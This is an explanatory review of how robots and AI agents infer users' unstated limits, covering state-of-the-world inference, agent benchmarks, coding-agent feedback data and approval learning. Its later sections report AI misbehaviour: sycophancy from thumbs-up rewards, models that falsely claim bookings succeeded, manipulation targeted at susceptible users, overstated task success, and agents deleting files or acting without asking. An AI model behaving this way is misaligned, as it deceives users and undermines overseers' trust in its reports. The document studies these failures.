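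In simulation, after ten pizzas, the error in the estimated weights was 0.15 with both buttons and the person's actions, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. With 21 real people making three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85, 1.01 and 0.91 in the same order, but the differences were not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). With both kinds of feedback, 36% of robot actions would have gone against the person's preferences, compared with 47% with buttons alone and 33% with actions alone, so adding buttons to actions did not clearly help.

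Candon and colleagues ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so the robot did not adapt during the experiment. Participants also picked their preference from a list whose features the method already had. The assumption of shared weights is the main difficulty for learning a comfort margin. Someone who puts the sauce on first probably wants the robot to pass the sauce first, but how close they reach to the robot doesn't show how close they want its arm to come to them.

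### Differences between people, and privacy

A robot that relies on bodily signals can work less well for some people than for others. In the wine glass experiments, participants whose brain signals were harder to classify had to correct the robot more often. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, depending on the person and the context. They also warn that a network may work less well for groups who were rare in its training data. The participants in *SensHRPS* were all between 22 and 35, so its results may not apply to older people who live with a robot.

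Personal calibration can reduce these differences, but it requires more data from each person, and the data are sensitive. A stop button records one decision about the robot, while a camera that films a face all day also records reactions to a phone call, a visitor or the news. This continuous coverage makes the signals attractive for learning but also intrusive. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique without consent to infer people's beliefs from their reactions to advertisements or political messages, and then influence them.

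More convenient sensors may make this worse. Kushina and colleagues suspect that wearing the glasses made participants more aware of being observed and may have changed how comfortable they felt. They suggest using remote cameras instead. That would remove the discomfort of wearing the glasses, but people would also forget more easily that the system was recording them.

Telling people how the system uses their reactions can change those reactions. Someone who knows that a frown makes the robot back away can frown on purpose. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot trying to get through busy walkways without disrupting anyone, where one person's deliberate reactions could affect everyone else. The reader alone in the corridor could conveniently ask for more space by frowning on purpose, but the frown would then be deliberate feedback, and the robot would have to interpret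 it as a request.

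## What can a system infer from the state in which people left their surroundings?

The signals discussed so far come from people who are present while the robot works, but a robot can also learn from what people did before it arrived. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that people have already shaped the rooms they use to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands beside a busy path, the people who walk there have probably been steering around it.

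*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains such inferences in terms of effort. Someone who didn't care about a vase would probably have broken it by now, so an intact vase suggests that someone took care to keep it whole. Dust settles on a vase whatever its owner wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence that the owner likes dust. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which nobody would build without caring about it.

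### Working back from the present state

The algorithm Shah and colleagues propose is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for $T$ steps and left it in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The robot didn't see what she did, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories $\tau$ that end in $s_0$:

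$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the noisy-choice model applied to each of Alice's actions, and $P$ describes how the world responds to them.

Suppose Alice has walked down a corridor five times, and each time she could either knock over a vase in her path or go around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the chance that a robot later finds the vase whole is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If she cares, and hits it on only 1% of trips, the chance is about 95%. A whole vase is therefore about 30 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, which gives the robot strong evidence that she cares.

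RLSP adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed state more probable. The direction of each step is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm treats each history as a demonstration and calculates how to change the weights to make that history more probable. It then averages these changes, counting a history more heavily if it is more plausible under the current weights $\theta$. In effect, it compares what Alice must have done to leave the room like this with what she would have done if the current weights were right.

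If a person making a single trip can take either of two equally long routes, and one of them incurs a penalty $w$ for hitting the vase, the vase survives with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. The slope of this probability's logarithm with respect to $w$ equals the probability that the person hits the vase, which is 0.5 when $w$ is 0 and about 0.05 when $w$ is 3. The slope never reaches zero, so fitting $w$ only to the observation that the vase is intact would increase it without limit. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, which makes large values of $w$ improbable.

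The robot then maximises $r_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}$, where $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the task. Any limit it has learned is therefore soft, because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, one of them with two versions of the task. They compared it with the task reward alone and with the two general-purpose penalties, one for deviating from the starting state and one for losing options (relative reachability). They tuned $\lambda$ for every method, which would be harder in a home, where the designer doesn't know the true reward. In the results below, the robot knows where Alice started.

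| Test | Task reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
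| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the vase test, the robot has to reach a purple door, and its shortest path runs through a vase. RLSP learned a penalty for broken vases. It also learned a small reward for standing on carpet, only because Alice's likely routes crossed carpet.

The next test adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty made the robot break the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants, and learned to leave the train alone.

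In the apple test, the task reward is zero everywhere. The basket is empty when Alice starts and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot kept picking them, while both penalties gave it no reason to pick any. Shah and colleagues question whether this is desirable, since a robot could carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

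In the battery tests, a train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and has put one in the train. In the easy version, the task reward covers both standing at the purple door and keeping the train running. In the hard version, it covers only standing at the door, although Alice still wants the train to run.

Both penalties treat using up the remaining battery as a side effect. In the easy version, the reward for a running train can outweigh the penalty if the penalty is small enough. In the hard version, nothing in the task reward can outweigh the penalty, and even with the penalty set to zero, the robot ignores the train. Relative reachability also does not penalize letting the train stop, because the train would have stopped if the robot had done nothing.

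RLSP treats the missing battery as evidence. Alice used a battery and the train is running, so the robot infers that she wants the train to run and delivers the other battery. It also infers that she dislikes having batteries around, because the two explanations fit the state of the room almost equally well. The mistake did no harm here, but it could if she were saving the last battery for a torch.

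### The vase nobody had reason to pass

In the last test, Alice started in the bottom left corner. The vase was far from her shortest path to her goal, but it was on the robot's path to the purple door. Alice could have broken it only by making a long detour, which was improbable whether or not she cared about vases. So RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

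In the earlier example, suppose an indifferent Alice would have hit the vase on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in two. After five trips, the vase would still be whole with a probability of 99.5% if she doesn't care about it and almost 100% if she does, so finding it whole favors the conclusion that she cares by only 1.005 to 1.

The two penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked. Breaking the vase incurs both, since it changes the room and can't be undone.

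RLSP did protect the far-away vase when the robot assumed Alice was equally likely to have started anywhere. From some starting points, such as the purple door, her shortest path would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had avoided it.

Uncertainty about where the vase was strengthens the evidence if it was far from Alice's path and weakens the evidence if it was in her way. With a 50% chance of each, the evidence from five trips is about 1.9 to 1, compared with 1.005 to 1 for a vase known to be far away and 30 to 1 for a vase known to be in her way. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern. In the ordinary vase test, the penalty for breaking the vase was weaker when the starting point was unknown. In the far-away test, the robot reached the right conclusion partly by considering trips that Alice never made.

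Jeon and colleagues propose a different likelihood, in which Alice chose the present state from all the states the room could be in. It averages the reward over every history that leads to a state, without weighting plausible histories more heavily. Under this model, even a far-away vase would be evidence, because Alice "chose" a room with the vase whole over one with it broken. But she would also have "chosen" a dusty vase over a clean one, so the robot would infer that she likes dust.

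### What the robot must already know

RLSP needs an accurate model of how the world works. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself would conclude that somebody had put the dust there. RLSP also needs suitable features. If the reward could be any function of the state, a function that rewarded only the exact state the robot found would explain that state perfectly.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice was active. In the corridor, if it assumed ten trips instead of five, the evidence that she cares about the vase would rise from 30:1 to about 930:1. Shah and colleagues found that when RLSP overestimated this time, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do, since two apples in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wanted apples. When it greatly underestimated the time, it learned little, because one or two actions could have served many goals.

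The method also assumes that the room is as Alice wants it. If her room is messy because she has been busy, the inferred reward gives no reason to tidy it. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a status quo bias. He finds that the state of a room is especially informative about what a robot should leave unchanged, which people tend to forget to mention. He suggests that the robot treat the inferred reward as a starting belief and update it as it interacts with the person. Shah and Krasheninnikov also suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was trying to preserve, so that a robot with its own task could adopt only the latter.

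A comfort margin is harder to infer in this way because passing close to someone usually leaves no trace, though wear on a carpet could reveal it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that could infer from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it. Similarly, a worn track that bends away from the reader's chair would show roughly how much room people leave around the chair, if nobody has moved it.

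### Larger worlds and learned features

RLSP computes its sums over every possible state, which is practical only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which samples histories instead. One neural network predicts the action that came just before the observed state, and another predicts the state in which the person took it. Repeating these predictions simulates the past one step at a time. The method then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, using behaviour based on the current reward weights, and adjusts those weights according to how the features of the two simulations differ. If the current weights reward broken vases, the forward simulations will contain a broken vase and the backward ones won't, so the reward for breaking vases falls.

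Another network learns the features from recordings of the environment, so nobody has to write them by hand. But the method still needs a simulator for the forward runs. When Lindner and colleagues tried to learn the forward model too, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the actual environment. The backward simulations covered at most ten steps in the main results, which is very short compared with the months a vase may have stood in a corridor. Extending them to 30 steps made the results worse, probably because errors accumulated.

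Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. Given a single state of the HalfCheetah robot balancing on its front leg, including its joint speeds, the method learned to balance fairly well, though the robot sometimes fell over. A simpler method that only rewarded resemblance to the observed state did not learn a similar behavior. For running backwards, however, the simpler method did better from a single state, scoring 12,443 to Deep RLSP's 5,730. A policy trained on the true reward scored 13,361.

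These tests covered learning skills. To test whether Deep RLSP could learn limits, Lindner and colleagues returned to the gridworlds and supplied the hand-coded features, because they didn't expect a network to discover that a particular door mattered. Deep RLSP then behaved like the original, and also learned nothing significant about the far-away vase. The experiments therefore don't show that it can learn a side-constraint using features it found itself. It still assumes that one person shaped the state, whereas most homes and offices reflect compromises between several people.

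### Little direct follow-up

Researchers seem to have done little since then to develop the method for side-constraints. The closest successor, *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models how people guess someone's goal from a single snapshot. In one of its tests, a fire alarm interrupts a person spelling a word with blocks, and the observer has to guess the word from the blocks left on the table.

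Chandra and colleagues describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the assumed length of the history, so their method considers histories of every length. It also allows for the person being only partway through a task. A robot that finds a ladder in the hallway while someone is painting the ceiling therefore wouldn't have to assume that the person wants a ladder there. The method's estimates correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. But it infers a person's goal, not what they are taking care to avoid while pursuing it.

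Robotics researchers also use the state of a room to learn how people organise their belongings. The robot in *ConSOR* (2023) infers the scheme behind a partly filled pantry, such as sorting by meal, and puts the remaining items away to match. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to explain people's arrangements by practicality, habit, similarity between objects and common sense. In both papers the robot's task is to arrange objects, so neither paper addresses what a robot with another task should leave alone.

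This research does show a difficulty in learning limits from a single state. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in the same simulated pantry, fridge or other piece of furniture. In the fridge data they examined, one person's arrangements varied more than arrangements generated by fixed rules. Someone might keep the peanut butter on different shelves at different times without minding which. A robot that sees the kitchen only once can't tell whether the jar has to stay where it is or just happened to end up there.

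## How do software agents learn limits that their users do not mention?

A software agent can delete a file, send a message or spend money when its user would not have wanted it to. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The task reward is the number of gigabytes it frees, and the side-constraints cover everything the user would be upset to lose. Few people would think to list these things in the request.

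Most of these agents run on large language models, whose training text covers so much about offices, families and computers that they can often guess a limit with no evidence from the user. For example, they can guess that a user would object to losing the only copy of a thesis, because almost everyone would. But people differ on whether an agent may delete last year's screenshots without asking, and the agent can learn a particular user's limit only from what that user has said or done before, so an agent can be good at guessing common limits and still be poor at learning one person's.

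### Guessing a limit from context

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how well agents guess what users leave unstated, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. A second language model simulates the phone by following a written description of its apps and settings and returning the result of each action the agent takes. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each use one earbud to listen to a podcast. Pairing and connecting takes two actions, but the phone is set to stereo with the balance far to the right, so one listener would hear the podcast badly. The agent can discover this by checking the audio settings. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to start it again.

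Another model checks the outcome against a list of yes-or-no criteria. This scenario has four: the colleague's AirPods are connected, mono is on, the balance is near the centre, and the podcast is playing through the AirPods. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario.

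Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a leaderboard for the same scenarios, describes a case closer to the laptop example. A user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six recordings are past a 90-day retention limit, but two of those are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and deleted only the two expired recordings that had no unfinished tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both score much higher overall, considered only the dates and deleted all four.

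The highest pass rate on the leaderboard is 53.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 45.9% at the same reasoning setting, but the difference could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3%, well below the older GPT-5's 44.9%. GPT-5.4 also took fewer steps per scenario than GPT-5, 4.0 compared with 5.6. This fits what Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found when they read through partial failures, which is that agents often acted without looking around first. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models, so it doesn't show how well the newest agents guess what users leave unstated.

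The pass rates also don't measure how often agents break unstated limits in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. They also revised drafts that were too easy. The agents couldn't ask the user anything, although one question about the recordings would have settled the matter. Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company, which has a commercial interest in finding gaps that more data might fill.

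### How much a person's past behaviour adds

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly compared guessing with learning in *Inferring the Unspoken*. The agent receives three recordings of a person doing chores in simulated homes, with no labels marking what matters. It then gets a vague instruction, such as to prepare an apple, in a room it hasn't seen. It has to work out which of the person's habits applies, such as washing fruit before cutting it, and plan accordingly. The benchmark has 290 such preferences and 5,000 test cases.

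The version published in 2026 includes GPT-5.5, which received the recordings as written logs. The table shows how often it named the right preference.

| Kind of preference | Without recordings | With three recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| The order in which to do things | 18.7% | 78.0% |

General knowledge was nearly enough for the preferences in the first row but almost useless for those in the second. Many limits on software agents concern order, such as showing a draft before sending it. The 82% also suggests that most of the simulated people in the first row wanted what people usually want. An agent that always follows common sense will do well on such a test but fail users with unusual limits.

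An agent that knows a preference may still fail to act on it. Xu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the agent's plan into the right one. For GPT-5.5, the average was 14.0 when it planned straight from the recordings, 7.5 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 5.0 when the researchers told it the preference. Much of the improvement came from prompting the model to think about the person's preference, and writing it down helped somewhat more. A deployed agent would also have to find the three relevant recordings among months of others, which the benchmark doesn't require.

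Some limits concern how an agent behaves, such as how often it asks for confirmation or how much it explains. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user one of 31 such preferences, which the user showed through the conversation without stating. Four models used software tools to carry out tasks, with and without a sample of earlier interaction. With the sample, the match between the agent's behaviour and the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, a gain of 18.5%. The gain ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ratings of the user's experience, averaged over seven aspects such as efficiency and mental effort, rose by 7.6%.

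Only the agents that received the sample were told to infer preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sample from that of the instruction. The four models being tested also judged the interactions. Five volunteers who rated 20 of the interactions broadly agreed with the models' judgments, but nobody asked real users whether the agents had become less annoying.

### After the user has objected

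*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use an objection once they have it. Each of its 307 household tasks has hidden limits. In the main test, these are about 20 facts about the home and 22 user preferences. The agent proposes a plan, for example to get the wrinkles out of a suit. A simulated user replies with only the limits that the plan breaks, such as having no iron or worrying about very hot tools. The agent keeps revising the plan until it breaks no limit, stops making progress or runs out of turns.

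GPT-5 did best, with an acceptable plan in 67.75% of tasks. An acceptable plan had to respect every limit and also be safe and likely to work. An agent can satisfy a long list of objections by proposing something useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found a plan that respected every limit in 91% of tasks, but only 35% of tasks ended with one that was also safe and likely to work.

Averaged over the ten models, the agents also violated a preference the user had already stated in about one of every two tasks, and contradicted a stated fact about the home in about one of every three. The simulated user was unusually helpful because it named each limit in plain words as soon as a plan broke it. Nobody carried out the plans, so breaking a limit did no harm. A real agent may send an email before the user can object, and the objection may be no clearer than "undo that".

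### Corrections, rejections and deleted code

The best record of how people object to real agents comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, which edit files and run commands for them. The figures here come from the September version, which has more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April 2026.

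In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common of these agents, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into corrections (the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed), rejections (the user refuses or undoes the work), and reports that the result doesn't work. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

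Users also give feedback by keeping or deleting the code that agents write. They committed 59.4% of it, meaning they saved it to the project's history, and deleted about 30%. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form. A deletion therefore usually means that the user rejected the code, although it doesn't show why.

Much of this feedback is about failures at the task, such as a button that still doesn't work, and not about side-constraints. The categories don't separate these failures from overstepped limits, so the 45.7% can't be read as a rate of broken limits. Language models assigned the categories, and the data cover only programmers who agreed to publish their sessions.

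Even a clear objection may not show which limit the user has in mind. In one session, the user asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began to run installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The user may object to any new software on the machine, to commands run without permission, or only to work outside the task. Any of these would explain the interruption. If the user later lets the agent run a test command without protest, a general objection to commands run without permission becomes less likely, but the other two explanations remain possible.

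In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to recover the reasons behind such objections. Language models read a recorded session and write down what the user wanted, what would satisfy each request, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. If the user complained about a commit because the work wasn't finished, the notes should include that reason. A simulated user built from these notes will then object to another agent's commit only if that work is also unfinished.

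To test this, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of a coding agent. They told one to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. The score rewarded finished work and fell with each extra message the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions scored higher in 52 sessions and lower in 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. When the simulated user instead followed a script of the real user's later messages, the win rate was 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

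The conditions therefore seem to contain information that a list of complaints lacks. But the avoiding agent's instructions came from the same session as the simulated user, so the test doesn't show that a limit learned in one session prevents an objection in a later one. The simulated users also weren't fully faithful to the real ones, since in about half of the replays they asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

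### Learning when to ask

An agent that is unsure of a limit can ask, but people soon tire of approving every action. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a person's approvals, refusals and corrections when to check in.

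Hedwig relies partly on written rules. The user can type that the agent must never write to files in a certain folder, and Hedwig turns this into a hard constraint, which blocks the action even if the language model proposes it. Hedwig also stores the user's corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions for later tasks.

It doesn't write down a rule for everything it learns, however. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, scores each proposed action from a list $x$ of 13 measured properties. These include the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the user has refused similar actions. The model is a logistic regression, whose standard form and update are

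$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-p)\,x .$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of approval, $w$ holds the weights on the properties, $b$ is a constant and $\eta$ is the step size. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the user approves and 0 if they refuse. If $p$ was 0.95, a refusal moves the weights 19 times as far as an approval would, so refusals change the model most when it had predicted approval with high probability.

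In a demonstration with a developer who wanted fewer interruptions, Hedwig silently took actions that scored above 0.90, listed those between 0.20 and 0.90 in a summary after taking them, and asked first only about those below 0.20. If the score is an accurate probability of approval, Hedwig would make a change that scored 0.25, which the user had a 75% chance of refusing, and mention it afterwards. The weights also change only when the user makes a decision, so once a kind of action scores high enough to go ahead without asking, the user no longer gets the question that could lower its score. The user can still withdraw permission for that kind of action, but has to notice the problem first.

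Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two programming tasks involving 11 file changes. They gave Hedwig an invented history of decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, and described the same attitudes to Claude Code in written instructions. According to a language model judge, the cautious developer would have wanted to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive one about none. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

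These results come from a single run per condition. Hedwig is a prototype, and nobody has yet tested it in a controlled study with users.

### A sentence, a score or a change to the model

An agent can store a learned limit in several forms, and the choice matters most when the limit turns out to be wrong. Suppose a user has approved purchases of £10, £15 and £20 and refused one of £60.

An agent could write itself a rule to ask before spending more than £50. The user can read this rule, change the amount to £30 and give it to a different agent. But the evidence only places the threshold between £20 and £60, and the rule leaves out that uncertainty. The agent may also ignore the rule. The cautious developer instructed Claude Code to ask before changing a function's signature (its name and inputs), but it changed two without asking. A spending cap is therefore safer if ordinary code outside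 the language model enforces it, which is how Hedwig enforces its hard constraints.

A separate penalty model could preserve the uncertainty about the limit, with a penalty that rises gradually between £20 and £60. It can also weigh several properties at once, but only those it measures. If the user refused the £60 purchase because of the shop, a model that measures only price will learn the wrong limit.

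Such a model is also harder to check than a sentence, even when it is as small as Hedwig's. Shukla and colleagues explain that a positive change in a weight makes approval more likely. After a history in which the cautious developer refused risky types of change, the weight on that risk rose by 0.24, and after the permissive developer's history, it fell by 0.33. Either the model had learned the opposite of what each developer wanted, or the explanation is wrong and a user who relied on it would misread the model.

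The remaining option is to train the language model further, so that the limit becomes part of its weights. This can capture habits that nobody has described or measured, and the agent doesn't have to look anything up. But one model usually serves many people, so one user's limit would apply to all of them unless the provider kept a separate version for each. Nobody can edit the limit directly in the weights, for example to lower it from £50 to £30. If the training also changes other behaviour, the developer will find out only by testing for it or from complaints.

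### What an approval is worth

All these forms depend on how the system interprets the times when the user did not object. A user can't object to what they didn't see, just as a person can't object to a robot that passes behind their back. They may also have no opinion yet about something they have never watched an agent do.

SWE-chat shows that keeping an agent's code can be a misleading sign of approval. Users kept 65.0% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the commits that agents wrote alone (0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15). A system that treated kept code as approved code would conclude that users were happier when they left the work to the agent, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that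 the higher acceptance may reflect less scrutiny.

The data omit some of the strongest rejections because the logging tool links sessions to commits and keeps no record when someone abandons the agent's work entirely. Recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and rated zero, the true average would be 59.

Users can also approve work because the agent has misreported it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

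Clicking "approve" is at least a deliberate act, but it can become a habit. Suppose a user approves 95% of requests without reading them, and reads the rest and refuses any action they object to. They will then approve an action 95% of the time if they object to it, and always if they don't. Each approval is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if they don't mind the action as if they do. Ten approvals in a row are still only about 1.7 times as likely, whereas a single refusal shows that they do mind. An agent that counts each approval as if the user had read the request will soon stop asking this user about anything.

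One remedy is to record how the person reviewed the request. Hedwig considers how carefully the developer looks at changes, and a system could give less weight to an approval that came half a second after a long list of edits appeared. It could also show people more of what they are approving. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of the turns users interrupted had stopped just after the agent finished a plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of agent actions. People seem more willing to object when they can see a plan and the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

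### When approval becomes the goal

So far, feedback has served as evidence of what a person wants. If a developer instead trains an agent to receive as much approval as possible, the agent can learn to get approval without respecting the user's limits. For example, it could bundle 40 edits into one request so that the user approves them without reading them.

Hedwig avoids part of this problem because its language model never receives the approval scores and doesn't train on the user's decisions. However, one of the 13 properties in the score is the model's stated confidence, and the weight on it rose for all three kinds of developer that Shukla and colleagues simulated. If somebody later trained the language model to trigger fewer questions, it could learn to state more confidence than its work justified.

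OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

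Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Most people would probably say they don't want an assistant to praise a bad plan. In training, however, this limit was soft, meaning that enough approval could outweigh it.

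Training on user feedback can teach models worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a model learned to claim that it had booked travel when the booking system had failed, because the user rated the conversation before finding out. In other settings, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

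In May 2025, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if its other metrics were good. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, describes a training reward that penalises sycophantic answers. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI could add the penalty because users had complained about the flattery, but the reward would still have no term for a limit that nobody has complained about.

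## Which preferences does the learned constraint leave out, and what follows?

An omitted preference is something the person cares about that the learned proxy (the cost function or rule the system has inferred) gives no weight. Users often don't complain about the omission until the system has already acted against the preference, so the developer may not know what to fix before then. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies a cost that has no term for the preference, so the system will still give up any amount of the omitted thing for the smallest gain in task reward.

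### Five ways to miss a preference that exists

Sometimes the learned constraint leaves out a preference because the situation that would have revealed it never arose. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person wants to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. If the laptop was the only such thing on the table, the robot may learn only to avoid laptops, and it will then carry coffee over a camera.

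In other cases the situation arose every day, but the limit never affected behavior. Suppose the reader in the corridor hates motor noise, and the robot carries only full cups all winter. It drives slowly to avoid spilling them, which keeps it too quiet for the reader to object. In spring it starts carrying books, and nothing it learned in winter stops it from speeding past the reader. Route C in the three-route example and the vase far from Alice's path went undetected for the same reason.

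The learned constraint also leaves out any preference that no feature can express. In a navigation task from *ILCL* (2025), the robot had to stay out of blue regions until it had visited a green one. A cost function that depends only on the robot's current position can't express this rule, because blue regions are off limits only before that visit.

The missing feature can also be a simple physical fact. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a network to learn a reward for feeding a person with a spoon from comparisons between pairs of simulated runs. When the network's inputs covered everything that mattered, including the food, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97% of attempts. Without information about the food, the network learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth, and the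 robot spilled the food and succeeded in 4% of attempts. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the information about the food was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

People may also have no chance to object to something they would object to. Suppose a user asks a software agent to share a report with one colleague, and the agent creates a link that anyone can open. The user sees that the colleague got the report, and neither of them finds out that others can open it. Someone recovering from a stroke may see a robot coming too close and be unable to reach the stop button in time. The data shows no objection in either case, so a system that counts silence as approval will wrongly learn that both actions were acceptable.

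Finally, the people affected may not be the people who supplied the data. An agent that sends reminders for a salesman learns from what he approves, and he is happy to chase a customer every day. The customer doesn't want daily reminders, but the agent gets no feedback from the customer. Experiments can have the same gap. The people who stopped the approaching humanoid were seated and mostly young, so the distances they chose don't show how much room someone on crutches wants.

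### Preferences that people have not formed yet

In all these cases, the user had a preference that the data missed. But someone who has never shared a home with a robot may not know whether they would mind one waiting behind their chair. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies this problem in shopping. A new hiker who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of a boot's tread) can't say what depth they want. Asking a question is enough to learn some preferences, but others require giving the user examples to react to or an explanation.

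Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and state their preferences on ten features, such as neckline and material. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After asking for examples, people could state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% after asking for an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. Each shopper has a target item taken from a real person's record of clothes, films or books. At first, the shopper is aware of only a few of the features that distinguish that item, and becomes aware of others only if the agent asks about them, shows them or explains them in a suitable way.

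Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences in advance. When it had to talk to the shopper instead, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. The best result in any of the three domains was 56%, for GPT-5.2 on clothes. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark also makes the task easier by assuming that preferences never change once formed.

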